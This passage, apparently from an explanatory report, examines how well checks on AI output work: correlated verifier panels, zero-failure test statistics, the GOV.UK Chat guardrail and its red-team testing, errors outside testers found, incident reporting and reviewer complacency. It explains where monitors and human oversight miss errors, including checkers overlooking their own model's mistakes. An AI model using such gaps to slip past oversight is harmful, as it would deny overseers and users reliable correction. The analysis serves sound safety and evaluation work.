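Watts and Sokol also prove that, under one condition, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending on checks rises. They estimate that the mathematics task could reach one failure in a trillion at about 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer. A more cautious estimate, which allows for some bad answers being more convincing than others, is about 109 times.

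If 1,000 checkers vote independently and half must approve, a good answer with an approval rate of 73% will almost certainly pass, and a bad one with a rate of 21% will almost certainly fail. Adding more checkers makes both kinds of mistake even rarer.

The condition is that at least one safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe answer. Suppose instead that one in every 1,000 generated answers contains an error that 95% of checkers miss. From each 1,000, a very large panel with an approval threshold of half would release the 380 good answers and this bad one, so about 0.26% of released answers would be bad. Adding checkers would not reduce this rate. Raising the threshold to 90% would make it much worse, because the panel would reject the good answers and still release the bad one.

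The estimates for the mathematics task come from 100 generated answers. If an error occurred in one answer in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain no example of it about nine times in ten. The sample therefore can't rule out convincing errors far more common than one in a trillion, and the one-in-a-trillion figure is an extrapolation. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their condition when the number of possible answers is huge. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept and advise users to run their own before relying on the method.

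The condition is also unusually easy to satisfy in this task because checkers saw only a final answer such as 7 or 5, whereas a letter to a patient can be written in many ways. If the checkers, like the model, treat a swollen calf as normal after knee surgery, a fluent and reassuring reply could get more approvals than one that sends the patient to a clinician.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when some errors are more convincing than others, up to errors that fool almost every check. In one example, half of all answers are wrong, a single check catches 70% of the wrong ones, and an answer must pass every check. Han compares independent checks with checks whose verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3:

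| Number of checks | Released answers that are wrong, independent checks | Released answers that are wrong, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The errors that survive the early checks are the convincing ones, so each later check catches a smaller share of them. The failure rate still falls, but much more slowly than exponentially. If 10% of the wrong answers passed every check, at least 9% of released answers would be wrong however many checks there were. Han's results come from mathematics and simulated data. They don't contradict the proof by Watts and Sokol, which assumes a gap between the best safe answer and the most convincing unsafe one.

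*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined systems that keep generating answers until a check approves one. Imperfect checks such as software tests or model judges approve some wrong answers, and each further attempt gives the model another chance to produce one of these.

Han recommends making the checks less alike before adding more of them, for example by using different sources of evidence. At the clinic, one check could compare the output with the advice sheets and another could compare it with the patient's own message.

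### What a test with no failures proves

If a system fails on a share p of answers, the chance of seeing no failures in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that found no failures. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

For SmartGuideline's clean test of 436 outputs, the limit is about 0.7%. Lower limits need much larger tests:

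| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Answers needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in a trillion | about 3 trillion |

Grading 30,000 answers at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If one answer failed, the test would need about 47,000 answers to support the same claim. A test of 3 trillion answers would take about 95,000 years at one answer per second.

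The rule assumes that graders recognise every failure, but people who check AI output miss many errors. If graders noticed only half of the hallucinations, the upper limit on the hallucination rate after a test of 436 answers with no failures found would double to about 1.4%. The rule also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking a model 1,000 questions ten times each produces 10,000 answers, but if the model nearly always repeats itself, they provide little more evidence than 1,000 answers would.

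A clean result applies only to the kind of failure the test counts. In Wu and colleagues' largest test, none of the answers the gates let through broke a rule, but a physician still found some of them potentially harmful.

The result also applies only to the system tested. Iyengar found that standard software tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A clinic that replaces its model with a better one may have fewer errors to catch, but it can't assume its checks will catch the same share of them.

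For the same reason, Han argues that a checker should be tested on errors from the model it will check, because errors from elsewhere may be easier to detect. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test of whether a checker is especially likely to miss its own model's errors. Researchers give each checker only wrong answers about medical images, hide which model wrote them, and compare how often it accepts answers from its own model and from other models. A checker that simply accepts too many wrong answers will accept both kinds at similar rates.

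### Why testing can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates

Engineers have had this argument about conventional software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy of such a system until it first failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

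Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is then about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

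In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately can evidently make the same mistakes, as language models from different companies do.

Testing can reveal that failures are dependent, but it can't rule out enough dependence to establish an extremely low failure rate. Butler and Finelli describe two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

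Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims about software reliability. A determined organisation can justify a claim of fewer than one undetected error in 10,000 answers, as long as it tests the whole process and its graders are good. A claim of a far lower rate has to rest on an argument about how the system works. For a fixed rule that compares drug names, someone can inspect the program and show that it will never pass a name missing from the report. Such an argument is much harder to make about omissions, because no programmer can list every warning that a letter might need.

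## Finding missed errors in live use

Some bad replies will reach patients however carefully the clinic tests its guardrail and its nurse. The clinic can look for them by rereading a sample of the replies it sent, and outsiders can test the system with their own questions. Patients and staff can also report errors, but only the ones they notice.

### Rereading a sample of delivered answers

In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, the clinic sent 7,762 replies, of which 67 were bad. Suppose a doctor rereads a random 200 of them. Such a sample contains fewer than two bad replies on average, and about 18% of the time it contains none. If the doctor overlooks half of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding nothing rises to about 42%.

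The doctor will find more errors by concentrating on risky replies. Suppose software flags 400 of the sent replies, for example because the patient has just had surgery, and 27 of the 67 bad replies are among them:

| | Replies sent | Bad replies | Bad replies expected in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 27 | 6.8 |
| Not flagged | 7,362 | 40 | 0.5 |

To correct errors, the doctor should start with the flagged replies. But the software missed 40 of the 67 errors, and the doctor can find those only by checking unflagged replies. Checking 100 of them gives only a rough estimate of how many errors the software missed, because each bad reply found represents about 74 in the whole unflagged group. A doctor who happens to find none may conclude that the software flags every error.

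A monthly review would also come too late for the knee patient, since a blood clot can become dangerous within days. But the review could lead the clinic to change the model's instructions before another patient writes in about a swollen calf.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, also reviews answers after users receive them. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), monitoring software flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review, and experts read conversation logs. GDS doesn't say whether the experts choose those logs at random. If they read only flagged conversations, they won't find errors in the conversations the software failed to flag.

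GDS has published much about this chatbot, including design decisions and test results, so outsiders can follow it from early tests to the errors a charity found after launch.

### How GOV.UK Chat got its guardrail

GOV.UK is the government's website for guidance on subjects such as tax, passports and pensions. Like AutoMedica's tool, the chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, and its answers link to the GOV.UK pages they draw on. GDS built the first prototype in July 2023. Before showing it to the public, GDS asked colleagues from across government to try to make the system misbehave, an exercise known as *red teaming* (GDS, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024).

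Later red teaming led directly to the output guardrail. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), a July 2024 decision record, explains that testers had found several problems the team didn't believe it could solve by rewriting the model's instructions. The team therefore decided to check each answer after the model wrote it.

The team considered running several separate checks, training a model specially for the job, or putting all the checks into one request to a general-purpose model. They chose a single request to GPT-4o. This approach had done well in tests, was cheaper and faster than making several requests, and helped the team meet the deadline for a live pilot.

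According to the record, GDS singled out false alarms for attention because they would block good answers. Misses would let inappropriate messages through, but the team considered this acceptable in a closed pilot. That is defensible for a small test but would be a poor choice for a service open to everyone, and the record says the team would need to assess and improve the guardrail's accuracy.

GOV.UK Chat's guardrail mainly looks for improper content. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists examples of what the guardrail should exclude, including personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, says the guardrail also checks language, tone and quality, and stops answers that give advice. A polite, well-written answer that misstates a tax rule could pass all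 of these checks.

The same record lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the only model that writes text for the system, so the model that wrote the answers also checked them. The FAA warns cockpit designers against a similar arrangement, but using one model for both probably matters little when the check only looks for something like an email address.

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that people tried 508 times during two public pilots to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and that the guardrails stopped every attempt. But GDS can only count the attempts it recognised, so the total might not include any that succeeded without anyone noticing.

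### Users who thought the answers couldn't be wrong

No human reviewer checks GOV.UK Chat's answers before the public sees them. The "Human review" section of the DSIT record says that users can see which pages an answer came from and that the chatbot encourages them to check those pages. The *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) make users responsible for checking that answers are accurate.

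Many users were badly prepared to spot errors. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some people thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought the answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, or that they would be able to spot any mistakes.

Someone who holds any of these beliefs has little reason to open a link. The belief about GOV.UK is understandable because the guidance is generally reliable, but a language model can still summarise it wrongly. Assuming one would spot a mistake is especially risky on a subject like tax, since people usually ask about a rule because they don't know it.

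GDS first tried a short warning on the start page, then a separate page headed "before you start". Neither worked well enough, so GDS replaced them with a series of messages inside the chat, timed so that people could read each one before the next appeared. The messages explained what hallucination is and warned that the chatbot could state wrong information confidently. They described this as a limitation of all generative AI so that users wouldn't think it was specific to GOV.UK Chat. Users then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

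After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot's answers could be inaccurate. That was much higher than in earlier tests, but GDS had asked the question slightly differently then, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the new messages.

People who understand the risk of errors may still not check an AI's answer. In experiments, general disclaimers have done little to change how people use AI advice, and most people who saw links beside an AI's answer never opened one.

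GDS has since shortened the warnings. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) describes three opening screens for the phone version. GDS uses one to explain what the chatbot is for, another to warn users that AI can make mistakes and ask them to check the sources, and the last to cover the use of their data. The team also condensed three introductory chat messages into one.

GDS believes the shorter text is just as clear, but gives no new figure to compare with the 80%. It also reports that the chatbot seemed more capable than users had expected from a government service. If that impression makes people trust the answers more, the warning matters more now than it did in 2024.

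### What the rise from 76% to 90% measures

GDS tested the chatbot on the public twice, first on a website and then in the GOV.UK app:

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |

It reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard GOV.UK sets for its published content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the user's question.

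By this strict standard, the share of inaccurate answers fell from 24% to 10%. GDS doesn't say which answers, or how many, the 90% accuracy figure is based on. If it is based on all 1,338 answers from the app pilot, the 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 92%. The earlier 76% figure may come from a different set of questions, so easier questions could explain part of the rise in accuracy.

An average also counts all failures equally. An answer that leaves out the size of a passport photo would count as much as one that wrongly tells someone they owe no tax.

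The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The answer rate used to be lower because the chatbot couldn't interpret the way some people phrased their questions, so GDS taught it to ask for clarification.

Users' opinions can't replace these reviews. In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it, but these figures are imprecise because GDS analysed only 45 responses. They also wouldn't reveal undetected errors, since a user wrongly told that they owe no tax may be very satisfied.

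GDS made the chatbot available to all app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched it on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions between those dates, and that it performed as well as in the recent pilot. If 12,000 of those questions received an answer, roughly 1,200 answers fell short of GDS's standard. Many of those would have been incomplete but harmless, though nobody outside GDS can tell how many.

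### What outside testers found

Within weeks of the launch, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people on low incomes with tax, tried the chatbot on common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes the results.

The chatbot gave some good answers. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filling in a tax return, it correctly said that the threshold for savings income was £10,000. It added that there could be other reasons to complete a return.

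But when LITRG asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister has to pay capital gains tax, the chatbot said no tax would be due. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the house is a second home that has gained £100,000 in value, the tax could exceed £20,000, and the owner normally has 60 days to report the gift and pay. Someone who believed the chatbot would miss the deadline and might not discover the mistake until the tax office wrote to them.

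Another question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter fuel payment, a benefit for older people. The chatbot's answer began with "No". That is true if the pension is their only income, but the limit is £35,000 of total taxable income, so savings interest of just over £2,000 would take the person past it. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG points out that some people will stop reading after the first line.

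The testers found these errors because they already knew the rules. An ordinary user who asked about the house would probably have had no complaint. Outside testers also choose their own questions, so they can try cases that the developer didn't think of.

But they can't measure how often real users receive wrong answers. LITRG found accuracy below GDS's 90% but gives no figure, and it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot doesn't draw on the tax authority's detailed manuals, so tax may be one of its harder subjects.

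GDS could find out how many people received the wrong answer about gifts. According to the DSIT record of the app pilot, the system stores questions and answers for 12 months. If the launched version does the same, staff could search for similar questions and check the replies. An outside tester who finds one error can therefore help the developer find many more.

A single test can also go out of date. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers changed materially over time, which someone who asked each question only once could easily have missed.

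Other outsiders have tested government information in different ways. Céline Gounder, a doctor and journalist, tested the US government's new chatbot and published her results the day after the chatbot launched in September 2026. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) found both right and wrong answers with just 37 questions. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has released a public set of questions about British government services, with software for grading the answers, so that others can repeat its tests and keep them current.

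### Why incident reports leave out most missed errors

Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines and also accepts reports about medical software. In the summer of 2025, the medicines regulator (MHRA) urged family doctors (GPs) to use it to report suspected inaccuracies in AI tools as well as injuries, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. The MHRA was especially concerned about hallucinations in AI scribes, which transcribe or summarise appointments.

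The MHRA searched its database and found no incident reports about AI scribes, but the scribes may still have made mistakes. The head of the Royal College of GPs told Pulse that the college knew scribes could produce inaccurate or invented details.

A GP's comment under the article suggests one reason for the lack of reports. The GP had assumed that doctors would treat AI notes as a first draft and read them over. The GP asked why doctors should report the software's mistakes when they don't report the ones they notice in their own drafts.

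If other doctors think the same way, the scheme will receive few reports of either kind of error. Doctors will correct the errors they notice without reporting them, and they won't know about the rest. That leaves the errors that somebody discovers later, for example when a patient asks about a diagnosis in their record that no doctor made. Even then, someone has to realise that the software caused the error.

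Hospitals have the same difficulty with ordinary medical errors. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared ways of detecting harm from treatment in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Voluntary staff reports had identified 4 cases. Reviewers who searched the same records for warning signs, such as an antidote to a drug overdose, found 354.

The clinic could copy this method by looking up every patient who went to hospital within two weeks of receiving a reply, and rereading those replies. It would then find the knee patient even if she, the nurse and the hospital all failed to connect her blood clot with the letter. But the method works only for errors that cause a visible event, and only if the clinic can see hospital records.

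Reports can still reveal patterns that local reviews miss. If five practices each find one invented allergy in a patient's notes, each may think it a fluke, but a regulator who receives all five reports may recognise a fault in the software. The regulator won't know how common the fault is, because the reports don't show how many notes the software wrote or how many errors went unnoticed. In its report on the second phase of the AI Airlock, its testing programme for medical AI, the MHRA recommends looking for ways to strengthen incident reporting for these products.

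### Whether reviewers stay careful

The clinic's figures are correct only if the nurse misses the same share of errors every month. The MHRA questions that assumption in the Airlock report, published in June 2026 after a year of work with seven products. The report concludes that people may scrutinise a tool less as it proves accurate, so human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. It recommends that manufacturers keep checking after a product's release that oversight still works.

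The evidence that users check less when a tool is consistently accurate is weaker than the finding's prominence suggests. It consists of one measurement and the opinion of workshop participants. TORTUS, an AI scribe, achieved a precision of 0.989 in real-world conditions. If precision here means the share of statements that are right, about one statement in 91 was wrong, not counting omissions. The participants expected users to check less after seeing such consistent results, but the report gives no measurements of users checking less over time.

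Participants in another workshop, held in February 2026, reached a similar view about a tool that summarises patient records for NHS clinicians. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records that participants doubted whether clinicians would keep reviewing thoroughly as they grew used to the tool. The participants placed more blame on the combination of software, workload and setting than on individual clinicians, and thought manufacturers should design products that encourage real review.

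The prediction is still plausible, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and an organisation has less to reward or correct when nearly every output is right. But these ideas come mostly from studies of other tasks or from theory. To measure the change directly, researchers would have to test the same clinicians with planted errors soon after they start using a tool and again months later.

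Manufacturers can already watch for indirect signs of missed errors. The workshop participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how often they send feedback. The MHRA also mentions how heavily people edit the text. If the nurse's average time per draft falls from sixty seconds to twenty, the clinic should find out why. The nurse may have become careless or simply quicker, or the drafts may have become shorter. Even a long review can miss information that was left out of the draft.

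A manufacturer may want to reduce human checking. DeepX AI, whose software helps assess skin lesions for possible cancer, explored whether a plan agreed in advance could let it phase out some of clinicians' confirmations. This could save time if the software is reliable. But each reduction would also remove some of the corrections that show whether the software is still reliable, so the manufacturer would need a random audit to replace them.

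The programme also found that a guardrail's performance can change between the laboratory and live use. TORTUS had one guardrail to remove hallucinations and another to resist users who try to manipulate the software. The hallucination guardrail worked consistently in both settings. The manipulation guardrail greatly reduced out-of-scope content in laboratory tests but had no significant effect in live use, because the doctors weren't trying to manipulate the software. A manufacturer that tests mainly against hostile users may learn little about the errors that ordinary users will encounter.

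How good the checks need to be depends partly on how well people would do without AI. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they couldn't guarantee better than 99% accuracy themselves, and that the seriousness of an error often becomes clear only later. The experts favoured a measure that combines the frequency and seriousness of errors.

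### What the law asks of human oversight

British rules on medical devices require manufacturers to monitor products after release, and an amendment passed in 2024 strengthened this duty. The MHRA acknowledges that the rules assume a change in performance is a distinct event that somebody can detect, and that regulators usually act after an identifiable incident. But an AI system may get worse gradually, without any incident that people connect to it.

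The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about oversight. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

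Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to resist it. Flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the Pakistani trial despite their training. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to test how many errors overseers catch, so a provider could train its customers' staff about automation bias without learning whether the training helps.

Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them, so the 15 days do not start if nobody connects a patient's injury with an AI system's answer.

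These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until those dates, a company can follow Article 14 voluntarily, but regulators can't enforce it.

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports a health professional's decisions if it meets several conditions. For example, it can't analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Software that gives such recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify for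 this exemption.

In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption. It had expected exempt software to offer a choice of recommendations. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

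The condition about independent review requires that clinicians be able to check a recommendation, but they don't have to actually check it. The condition also works better for false statements than for omissions, such as the one in the knee patient's reply. Makers of exempt software don't have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, as medical device makers must.
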